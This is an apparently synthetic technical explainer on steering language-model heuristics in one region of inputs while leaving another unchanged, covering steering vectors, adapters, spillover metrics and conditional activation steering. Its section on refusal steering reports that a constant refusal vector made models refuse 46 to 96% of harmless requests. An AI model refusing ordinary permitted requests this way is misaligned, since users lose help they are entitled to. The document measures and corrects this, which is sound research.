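# Steering a language model's heuristics in permitted regions of input while leaving forbidden regions unchanged

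## What it means to steer a heuristic in one region of inputs

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction many times. Training gives the model general abilities and also shortcuts, or heuristics. Steering a model means changing one of its tendencies after training, without building a new model. Most work on steering changes the tendency on all inputs. A narrower and harder problem is to change a shortcut on one specified set of inputs while leaving the model's answers on another set unchanged.

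### A shortcut in logic

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, whatever the words in it refer to. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) gives this example: all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, since cows also need water and are not flowers. Language models often call such arguments valid, and they also reject valid arguments whose conclusions are absurd. Psychologists have known about the same bias in people for decades and usually call it the content effect.

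Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured the size of this content effect in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They asked models to label syllogisms as valid or invalid, then sorted the results by whether the conclusion was believable, meaning true in the real world. Without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, correctly labeled 100% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 61% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, its accuracy was 67.5% with believable conclusions and 98% with unbelievable ones. The content effect is the average of these two gaps, which are about 39 and 31 percentage points, and comes to 0.348. A value of 0 means believability has no influence on accuracy, and 1 means it determines every answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the content effect fell to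 0.096.

Believability serves here as a heuristic, a learned shortcut that maps surface features of an input to an answer without the full reasoning the task requires. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes shortcuts in nearly the same terms. Such heuristics also appear outside logic. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that most models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away because it is close.

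Some researchers instead use "heuristic" for what particular neurons do inside the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) distinguishes the two senses and uses the behavioural one, which defines a heuristic by the structure of the task. The behavioural sense is more useful for steering because anyone can check it against questions and answers, but it does not specify what happens inside the model. The same paper notes that a heuristic and an exact computation may coexist in one model, so a change in the answers does not show that the heuristic is gone.

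### Permitted and forbidden regions

Relying on believability is appropriate when someone asks whether a statement is true, such as whether roses are flowers, because they want the model to use what it has learned about the world. It is a problem only when the question is whether an argument is valid. A sensible aim is therefore to weaken the heuristic on questions about validity and leave it unchanged on questions about truth.

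The first set of prompts is the permitted region, where the intervention is meant to change behaviour. The second is the forbidden region, where it must leave behaviour unchanged. A request for a soup recipe belongs to neither region unless someone assigns it to one. Many projects assign everything outside the permitted region to the forbidden one.

Maraia and colleagues divide syllogisms into those where logic and believability agree and those where they conflict. One way to define the permitted region is to use the conflicting syllogisms, since the shortcut gives wrong answers only on those. But sorting a new syllogism into that group requires knowing whether it is valid, which is the question the model is asked. The division therefore works well for scoring a finished experiment but badly as a rule for when to steer a running system.

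The efficacy of an intervention is how far it changes behaviour in the permitted region as intended. Its specificity is how far it leaves everything else unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses "specificity" in this sense when comparing ways of adapting models. Spillover is any change in behaviour that the intervention causes in the forbidden region. One way to measure spillover is the KL divergence between the model's output probability distributions before and after the intervention, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

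A region of inputs is permitted or forbidden according to whether the intervention may change the model's behavior there, not whether the topic is acceptable. "Forbidden" is easy to misread, especially in work on refusal, where many of the methods come from. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones as usual. Their intervention induces refusal, so the harmful prompts are the permitted region, although a content policy would call their topics forbidden. The harmless prompts are the forbidden region, because the intervention must do nothing there. Another of their rules makes the model refuse whatever is not about legal advice. Under that rule, legal questions are the forbidden region and all other prompts are the permitted one.

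### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer is called the activation, usually written h.

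Each layer has two working parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms what is there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a contribution and adds it:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ − 1 + contribution of layer ℓ

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

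This design makes it easy to intervene. If an engineer adds a vector to the stream at layer 15, every later layer reads the altered sum, and the addition stays in the sum unless a later contribution cancels it. Whether the addition does anything useful depends on how the model represents concepts. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept such as sentiment or truth corresponds approximately to a direction in the space of activations, so moving along that direction strengthens the concept. Some concepts do not fit this pattern, but Ostermann and colleagues rely only on the weaker claim that such structure is common and stable enough for steering to work in practice.

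### Making a steering vector from contrasting examples

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Turner and colleagues introduced the present form of the idea, activation addition, in 2023. Earlier methods ran a separate optimisation to find each vector, but activation addition needs only two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), the later version of their paper, describes running the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recording the activations at a chosen layer, subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and multiplying the difference by a coefficient. The software then adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

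A single pair of prompts contains a lot of accidental detail, so later researchers used sets of examples. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) traces this change from one pair to an average over many. Three methods are now common.

The difference in means is the simplest. One collects positive examples, which show the wanted behaviour, and negative examples, which do not, and takes

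v = (mean activation of the positives) − (mean activation of the negatives).

The second recipe uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Lee and colleagues pool the positive and negative activations, subtract the overall mean, and keep this direction, called the first principal component. Its sign is arbitrary, so someone must choose it. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, chooses the sign that aligns the component with the positive class.

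The third recipe trains a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the weights that best separate positive activations from negative ones, and the list of weights becomes the steering vector (*When is Your LLM Steerable?*, 2026).

An invented example shows how much the recipes' results can differ. Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and we recorded the activation just before the answer for four syllogisms, two about animals and two about plants. In each pair, the model answered one by logical form (the positive) and one by believability (the negative). Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) build their vector from a contrast of this kind in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*.

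- Animals: positive (2, 0), negative (0, 0)
- Plants: positive (4, 2), negative (2, 2)

The mean of the positives is (3, 1) and the mean of the negatives is (1, 1), so the difference in means is (2, 0). Changing the subject from animals to plants moves both points of a pair by (2, 2), but this shift cancels out because each subject appears as often among the positives as among the negatives.

| Recipe | Direction, scaled to length 1 |
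|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) |
| First principal component, all four points | (0.85, 0.53) |
| First principal component, positives only | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Probe weights | (0.71, −0.71) |

The principal component of all four points tilts towards subject matter, because subject also spreads the points out. With the positives alone, a variant also called PCA, the direction reflects only subject matter. The probe tilts the other way, and its score, the first number minus the second, is 2 for both positives and 0 for both negatives, whatever the topic. Real data are never this clean, but an imbalance between the two sets of examples still ends up in the vector, and PCA can pick up irrelevant variation even when the sets are balanced.

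The wording of the examples and the token at which one reads the activation also matter. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied only these choices and kept the method of intervention fixed. Vectors read from the last token of a prompt that asked for a behaviour, before any answer, succeeded 48% of the time on average across three models. Vectors averaged over the tokens of an answer that displayed the behaviour succeeded 20% of the time. The paper concludes that steering works best with vectors taken from the state in which the model is about to produce the behaviour. The tasks included mentioning dogs, writing with emoji and refusing requests. How far the figures hold for reasoning shortcuts is an open question.

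With the vector in hand, the intervention is one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation before the change, h' is the activation after it, and α is the steering strength, the number by which the software multiplies the vector before adding it to h. Suppose the difference-in-means vector is (2, 0), a new syllogism's activation is (1, 1), and the later layers answer by form when the first number exceeds the second by more than 1, and otherwise by believability. Without steering, the difference is 0, so the model answers by believability. A strength of 0.25 moves the activation to (1.5, 1), where the difference is only 0.5 and the model still answers by believability. A strength of 1 moves it to (3, 1), where the difference is 2 and the model answers by form. A negative strength would move the activation in the opposite direction.

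Vectors of this sort are easy to compute, and the difference in means keeps much of its effect with only a few examples, but they are not the best available control. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Directions computed from activation statistics generally caused more side effects for a given effect than trained interventions did. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written instruction in the prompt without also causing more side effects overall.

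### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

The other family of methods changes the model's weights, the fixed numbers each layer uses to compute its contribution. Fine-tuning resumes training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The software repeatedly compares the model's output with the wanted output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) trains 65,536. Targeted fine-tuning is further training meant to change a model's behaviour only in the permitted region.

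Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both families as a shift in a layer's output. A steering vector adds αv, and an adapter adds BAh, optionally scaled by a strength. Because only the adapter's shift depends on the activation h, an adapter can be trained to produce a large shift on one input and almost none on another. The formula doesn't guarantee this selectivity, and Ostermann and colleagues list unintended drift in behaviour among the known drawbacks of full fine-tuning. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) makes the connection between the families more exact by treating an activation edit as a rank-1 adapter, which can shift the output along only one direction.

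### Why a constant vector ignores regions

In the formula h' = h + αv, neither α nor v depends on the prompt. Activation addition's inventors compared their vectors to extra bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output for every input. *IDEEA* (2026), a paper that proposes an alternative, calls all such methods input-independent steering and identifies this independence as their central limitation.

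The two-number example makes the consequence plain. Suppose that the question whether it is true that roses are flowers, which lies in the forbidden region, has the activation (3, 3). The margin is 0, so believability decides, as it should. Adding (2, 0) moves the activation to (5, 3). The margin becomes 2, and the model now treats a question of fact as one of logical form. In general, if the later layers compare a weighted sum w·h with a threshold, steering changes that sum to

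w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

The added term does not depend on h, so it moves every prompt towards the threshold by the same amount, inside and outside the permitted region. The term is zero only if α = 0 or the vector is perpendicular to w, and then nothing changes in the permitted region either.

Real networks are nonlinear after the point of intervention, so the same shift can have different effects on different prompts. The model's answer to a forbidden prompt that starts far from the threshold will also stay the same, though the probabilities change. A constant vector can therefore look quite specific if all the forbidden prompts in a test start far from the threshold.

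Experiments support this argument. Lee and colleagues found that a plain refusal vector made models refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the logic example. They computed one difference-in-means vector for validity and another for plausibility, and found that the two point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64. A step along the validity direction therefore also moves about half as far along the plausibility direction. At some of the later layers, the validity vector flipped many of the models' answers about whether plain statements were true. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the vector's sign for each example to push against the model's original answer, so their results measure how strongly the vector can affect the forbidden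 region, not how many errors one fixed setting would cause. A constant vector may also fail inside the permitted region. Valentino and colleagues found no fixed strength that reduced the content effect in every model they tried.

### Regions of input and regions of activation space

The obvious remedy is a gate, a test on the input or its activations that decides whether, or how strongly, to intervene. One complication is that the permitted and forbidden regions are sets of prompts described in words, such as "questions about validity" or "requests for legal advice", while a region of activation space is a set of vectors described by a formula. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a region of activation space. It trains a classifier on activations, defines the safe set as all vectors that the classifier scores at zero or above, and corrects the activation when it is about to leave that set.

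The permitted and forbidden regions are sets of prompts, but the software that adds steering vectors handles only activations. A method that gates on activations therefore needs a way to infer a prompt's region from its activations. The usual approach is to run sample prompts from both regions through the model, record their activations, and look for a test that separates the two groups. Lee and colleagues do this with a condition vector, a second vector used only to detect the kind of prompt.

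How well a bridge works depends on the examples used to build it. In the two-number example, the new syllogism sits at (1, 1) and the question of fact at (3, 3). A gate based on these two prompts alone might open whenever the numbers add up to less than 4, but it would then stay shut on both of the plant syllogisms, whose sums are 4 and 6. A gate that opens when the second number is below 2.5 handles all six prompts correctly. If another question of fact turned up at (2, 1), in the middle of the syllogisms, no straight line could separate the groups, and the engineer would have to read a different layer or token, use a more flexible test, or accept some errors. Errors reduce efficacy when the gate stays shut on a permitted prompt and cause spillover when it opens on a forbidden one.

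A prompt corresponds to many points, because the model computes an activation for every token at every layer and computes new ones as it writes its answer. An activation can therefore cross the boundary halfway through a reply, even though the prompt hasn't changed. Whoever builds the gate has to decide which activations to test and whether a decision made at the start should hold for the whole reply.

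## Drawing the regions and setting the success criteria

Every method of regional control, gated or not, depends on a definition of the regions. Before changing the model, the engineer should write down which prompts belong to each region and which results will count as success. Deciding afterwards is risky because an experiment produces many numbers, and some will look good by chance.

### Specifying a region

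The shortest specification is a category rule, a sentence that sorts prompts by what they ask. In the logic example, the permitted region might be every prompt that asks whether a conclusion follows from given premises, and the forbidden region might be every prompt that asks whether a statement is true. Such a rule covers prompts that nobody has written yet, but some prompts are ambiguous. Someone who pastes in the argument about roses and asks "Is this right?" could mean either question. The engineer has to assign prompts like that to one region or exclude them from both.

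To test the rule, several people label real prompts as permitted or forbidden. If they often disagree, the rule needs rewriting. Li and colleagues, who studied the car-wash question, used a strict version of this check for CORE-100, their benchmark of 100 everyday decisions. Five raters judged each version of a scenario, and a scenario stayed in only if at least four preferred the same action. The researchers set this threshold before querying any model, and they dropped 41 of 141 candidates. One failed because it assumed jewellery shops can't replace watch batteries, though many do.

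Most examples collected this way are easy. A syllogism and a soup recipe differ in almost every respect, so unchanged behavior on the recipe is very weak evidence that an intervention is selective. The informative prompts lie close to the boundary, and the best way to get them is to write pairs that differ only in the feature that determines the region. For syllogisms, both prompts can contain the same premises and conclusion, but the model has to judge whether the conclusion follows in one and whether it is true in the other.

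The two prompts in a pair should differ in little besides the intended change, because any extra words may also change the model's answer. In CORE-100, the two versions differ by at most two words in length and have a character similarity of at least 80%. One pair changes only "couch" to "lamp", since a person can carry a lamp home but not a couch. In HOB, an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, pairs differed by about ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs they audited met CORE-100's standard.

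Research on model editing, which changes a model's weights to replace single facts, offers another way to build hard prompts. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) tested edits such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The model should still answer "French" when a neighbouring prompt asks for Montesquieu's native language. The researchers made this test harder by putting the edited statement before the neighbouring question. With one editing method, ROME, the model preferred the correct answer on 79% of the original prompts but only 33% of the harder ones. The unedited model's score also fell, from 83% to 63%, because the added sentence is itself distracting. A hard test therefore needs the unedited model's results on the same prompts as a baseline.

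### The car-wash study and paired scoring

Suppose an intervention makes a model answer "drive" to the car-wash question, which is correct because the car has to be there. The model may now be considering whether the car is needed, or it may have become more inclined to say "drive" whatever the question. We can tell which by asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The model will say "walk" if it is considering whether the car is needed, but will still say "drive" if it has only become more inclined to give that answer.

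Li and colleagues built their scoring on this contrast. Let p_A be the probability that the model chooses the cautious action (driving) when the hidden constraint applies, and p_R the same probability after an edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model has S = 1. A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0. Tests usually include only questions where the constraint applies, so they measure only p_A and would give this model a perfect score.

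Ten models were tested on CORE-100 in July 2026, with seven samples per prompt. Every model applied absent constraints more often than it missed real ones, so p_A overstated how well each model performed.

| | Cautious answer, constraint present (p_A) | Cautious answer, constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
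| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| A model that is always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on p_A and fourth on selectivity. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios stayed in the benchmark.

For regional steering, the constraint-present questions are the permitted region and the constraint-removed questions are the forbidden one. The researchers tested corrective instructions rather than activation edits, and their results show how testing only one region can mislead. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its HOB score by nine points. On CORE-100, the same instruction left p_A almost unchanged and raised p_R by 0.049, so selectivity fell. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the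 most important resource was unavailable barely changed its p_A but raised its p_R by 0.31.

A separate experiment with seven open models suggests why this happens. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible over short distances. The two curves had nearly the same shape in every model, and the need to bring the car lowered the car-wash curve by a roughly constant amount. Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended driving at 100 metres, because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. A constant steering vector could make the other six models give the same right answer by lowering both curves, and only the coffee-shop questions would show that it had changed both.

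Grading needs as much care as the questions. A language model judge whose instructions mentioned the constraint marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions with the constraint removed. It made no errors when given only the question, the correct answer and the response. A region's average score can also obscure weaker performance on part of it. The ten models chose correctly in 73% of cases where an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, and in at least 92% of cases for each of the other four kinds of constraint.

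### Formulas for efficacy and spillover

Let P be the set of permitted test prompts. For each prompt x, let s(x) be 1 if the original model shows the intended behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let s'(x) be the same score after the intervention. Efficacy is the average change:

efficacy = (1/|P|) Σ [s'(x) − s(x)], summed over x in P

For syllogisms, the content effect, which is the gap in accuracy between believable and unbelievable conclusions, seems a natural choice for s, but it has to be reported with accuracy. A model that called every argument invalid would have a content effect of zero, because it would get every valid argument wrong and every invalid one right, whether or not the conclusion was believable.

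Spillover needs two measures. With F as the set of forbidden test prompts, and a(x) and a'(x) as the answers before and after the intervention, the simpler one is the share of changed answers:

changed answers = (1/|F|) Σ 1[a'(x) ≠ a(x)], summed over x in F

The bracket counts 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they match. The other measure is the mean KL divergence, where p and p' give the probability of each next token w before and after the intervention:

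mean KL = (1/|F|) Σ Σ p(w|x) log [p(w|x) / p'(w|x)], summed over x in F and over all tokens w

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues introduced this measure for neighbouring prompts because earlier scores used only the probabilities of the old and new answers, and so missed changes to every other token. For answers longer than one token, the usual procedure is to feed the original model's answer to both versions of the model and average the divergence over the answer's token positions. If each version generated its own answer, the two texts would soon differ, and the measure would be comparing predictions for different sentences.

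Counting changed answers cannot replace measuring KL divergence, or the reverse, because either measure can miss a change that the other detects. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and the intervention moves these to 0.6 and 0.4. The answer is still "yes", but the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. On another prompt, the intervention moves the probabilities from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52. The answer changes, but the divergence is only about 0.003. Changed answers are worth counting because users notice them, and KL divergence helps identify prompts that have moved towards the threshold without crossing it.

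Because KL has no natural scale, a limit on it needs calibration. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed grew roughly as the square root of the mean KL, multiplied by a factor between 0.13 and 0.57 that depended on the model and the text. A mean KL of 0.01 could therefore correspond to changes at between 1.3% and 5.7% of positions. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, tracked the changes much better, with a typical ratio of 1.05. These figures may not carry over to steering, because compression pushes a model towards and away from its decision thresholds about equally often, while a steering vector pushes in a chosen direction.

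Some answers change without any intervention, because restarting the software or grouping prompts differently can alter the arithmetic slightly and change a close decision. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small decision models, credits Blagojevich and Sunderland with counting only the changes beyond those that such technical variation produces. For a steering test, this means running the unmodified model twice and recording how often its answers differ.

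### Why accuracy can stay the same while answers change

Many evaluations report only accuracy on the forbidden set before and after. Suppose that the set has 300 prompts in all, and that an intervention turns 12 correct answers into wrong ones, turns 12 wrong answers into correct ones, and replaces 6 wrong answers with different wrong answers. Accuracy does not change at all, but 30 answers have changed, or 10%. In general,

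change in accuracy = (gained − lost) / n

changed answers = (gained + lost + wrong to differently wrong) / n

This cancellation is common in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with the originals and found that accuracy differed by at most about 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The paper calls these switches flips, and they exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting those changes too raised the total by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

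The harm and good done by a disturbance can balance even though a four-option question has three wrong options. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence. Wrong answers tend to have a narrow lead over the runner-up, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. In one 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of the correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. At least a third of the changed incorrect answers became correct.

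A similar problem affects interventions that target behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, made 2,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B with a standard method, then tested the model on facts that the edits should have left alone. The most probable next token changed on about 23% of the queries, but accuracy rose from 21.3% to 23.4%, so accuracy alone would make the edits look harmless or even beneficial. Accuracy was misleading partly because the answer key was a poor record of the behaviour to preserve. On another common dataset, the model's original answers matched the key only a third of the time. The right reference for a forbidden region is the model's own output before the intervention, including its mistakes.

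### General capability

An intervention can also damage abilities that neither region covers. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, measure this as

Δ = m(steered model) − m(original model)

where m is a score for knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems) or fluency, which they derive from how predictable the generated text is to a language model. This is the broadest of their three kinds of specificity; the others concern closely related behaviour and hostile prompts. Each score needs its own Δ, since an average over the three could conceal a collapse in one.

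Most of the steering methods they tested had little measurable effect on these scores. The clear exception was a trained vector that lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33. But whether an effect is measurable depends on the size of the test. On Llama 3.1 8B, a difference-in-means vector lowered MMLU accuracy by seven points, and with 500 questions the researchers did not find that drop statistically significant. A specification should therefore state the largest acceptable loss and require a test big enough to detect it. Stronger steering usually causes larger losses, especially in reasoning.

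### What AxBench measures

AxBench is a widely used benchmark for steering, so a developer may offer an AxBench score as evidence of control. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, chose 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two Gemma 2 models bring each one into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model acting as judge gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

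score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer that mentions the bridge perfectly and reads well but ignores the instruction therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. Each concept has ten instructions, half for choosing the steering strength and half for testing it, so a method cannot benefit from tuning its strength on the test instructions.

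An instruction in the prompt scored highest, averaging 0.89 out of 2. LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that learns a small edit to the activations, scored 0.74, and LoRA scored 0.62. The best steering vector, which Wu and colleagues trained to both detect and produce the concept, scored 0.54. The difference in means scored 0.24, and sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many rarely active features, scored 0.17.

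That last result now looks too low. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used human-tagged text to choose and label the features, and tuned the strength for each one separately. Their sparse autoencoders came close to the LoRA score. Prompting stayed ahead, so every comparison should include a well-written instruction as a baseline. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also reports that the judge tends to favour longer answers, so scores are comparable only at the same length limit, which is 128 tokens by default.

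AxBench does not test regions. In its steering task, the concept is supposed to appear in every answer, whatever the instruction, so there is no forbidden set where steering would be penalized. A constant vector that makes the model mention the bridge in every reply does what the benchmark rewards. Wu and colleagues did write near-boundary examples, in which a related word appears in a different sense, but used them only in a separate concept-detection task. Difference in means was among the best methods on that task, ranking a random positive example above a random negative one about 94% of the time. A direction that steers weakly can therefore still be a good basis for a gate.

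### How many forbidden prompts to test

Suppose that an intervention changes none of the answers to 300 forbidden prompts. The true rate of change could still be above zero, because a rare event can fail to turn up in 300 trials. If the true rate is r and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no changes is (1 − r)^300. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

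(1 − r)^300 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a test finds no changed answers on 300 forbidden prompts, the true rate of change could therefore still be as high as about 1%. On a service that receives a million forbidden prompts a day, that is about 10,000 changed answers. When a test of n prompts finds no changes, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n, which gives 3% for 100 prompts and 0.1% for 3,000. The limit is higher if the test finds changes. For 300 prompts, it is 1.6% with one change and 2.6% with three.

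The calculation is valid only if the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less information than 300 separate questions. A bound computed from ordinary prompts also doesn't apply to prompts near the boundary, where changes are more likely, so each kind needs its own sample and its own limit.

### An example specification

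The following specification covers the syllogism case, with a model that answers in one word. The thresholds are illustrative, and a medical or legal service might need stricter ones. The engineer sets every threshold in advance, chooses the steering strength on separate prompts, and runs the final test once. The intervention passes only if it meets every requirement.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
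| Permitted region | Prompts that give premises and a conclusion and ask whether the conclusion follows |
| Forbidden region | Prompts that ask whether a statement is true |
| Labels | At least four of five readers agree on the region of each test prompt |
| Repeatability | Two runs of the original model give identical answers on all forbidden prompts |
| Efficacy | At least 90% accuracy in each of four groups of 250 syllogisms: valid or invalid, with a believable or unbelievable conclusion |
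| Spillover, near the boundary | At most 4 changed answers when the same 1,000 syllogisms come with a question about whether the conclusion is true |
| Spillover, ordinary prompts | At most 4 changed answers on 1,000 separate questions of fact, drawn at random from real use |
| Probability shift | Mean KL of at most 0.001 on each forbidden set |
| General capability | Losses of more than 2 points ruled out at 95% confidence on MMLU and on GSM8K, and no more than a 2% rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is |
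| Baseline | The same tests for a written instruction that asks the model to judge validity only by logical form |

With four changes in 1,000, the upper limit on the true rate of change is about 0.9%. The efficacy requirement also caps the content effect at 0.10, because no two groups can differ by more than 10 points. A model that calls every argument invalid fails the requirement, and so would the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scores 61% on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

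## Switching the intervention on only inside the permitted region

A constant steering vector can rarely stay within a limit such as four changed answers per 1,000 forbidden prompts, so it needs a gate. Some gates run once on the whole prompt and switch the vector on or off, while others run on every token and scale the vector up or down. All gates make mistakes, and how much these matter depends largely on how common permitted requests are.

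### Conditional activation steering

The best-known gate is conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025. It pairs the condition vector c, which detects the kind of prompt, with a behaviour vector v, an ordinary steering vector that here induces refusal.

For the behaviour vector, the researchers took 100 ordinary instructions and attached 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, giving 10,000 contrasting pairs. For the condition vector, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and kept the first principal component. Each layer has its own behaviour vector and condition vector.

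When a new prompt arrives, the software takes its activation h at one chosen layer and projects it onto the condition vector, which keeps only the part of h that lies along c:

proj = (h·c / c·c) c

It then computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its own projection:

s = (h·proj) / (|h| |proj|) = |h·c| / (|h| |c|)

If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. The activation's length and the sign of its component along c both cancel out, so (−3, 4) also gives 0.6. In practice, Lee and colleagues apply tanh, which compresses large values, to the projection before computing the similarity.

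The last step compares s with a threshold θ:

h' = h + f(s) α v

Here f(s) is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of θ and 0 otherwise. When f(s) is 0, the model computes exactly what it would have without the intervention, so there is no spillover.

A grid search on the training prompts tries many combinations of layer, threshold and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. It keeps the combination with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of openings that are correct) and recall (the share of permitted prompts on which the gate opens). Lee and colleagues searched only the first half of the layers. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the resulting rule opens the gate when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. The software then adds the behaviour vector at layer 15 and at layers 17 to 24, so the check is finished before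 the intervention changes any layer. These settings do not transfer between models. For Zephyr, another open model, the gate opens when the similarity at layer 2 is above 0.558.

### Results on harmful and harmless prompts

The test used 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts held out from training. Harmful prompts are again the permitted region. The table gives refusal rates (%) for four of the seven models.

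| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always on | Harmful: gated | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always on | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

The gate removed nearly all of the unwanted refusals and kept most of the wanted ones. The rates also allow a rough estimate of how often it opened. If its openings had nothing to do with whether the model would have refused anyway, then

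gated rate = g × (always-on rate) + (1 − g) × (unsteered rate)

where g is the share of prompts on which the gate opened. For Hermes 2 Pro, g comes to about 81% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. For Zephyr, it is about 83% and 7%.

These results are weaker evidence of regional control than they look. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and few were likely to lie near the boundary. A better test would have included questions that mention violence or drugs for innocent reasons. Lee and colleagues also report only refusals, which rose from 5 to 12 among the 500 harmless prompts for Hermes 2 Pro, so other answers may have changed without being counted. Some ordinary answers may also have been counted as refusals, because the scoring looked for any word from a list that included "harm", "illegal" and "consequences".
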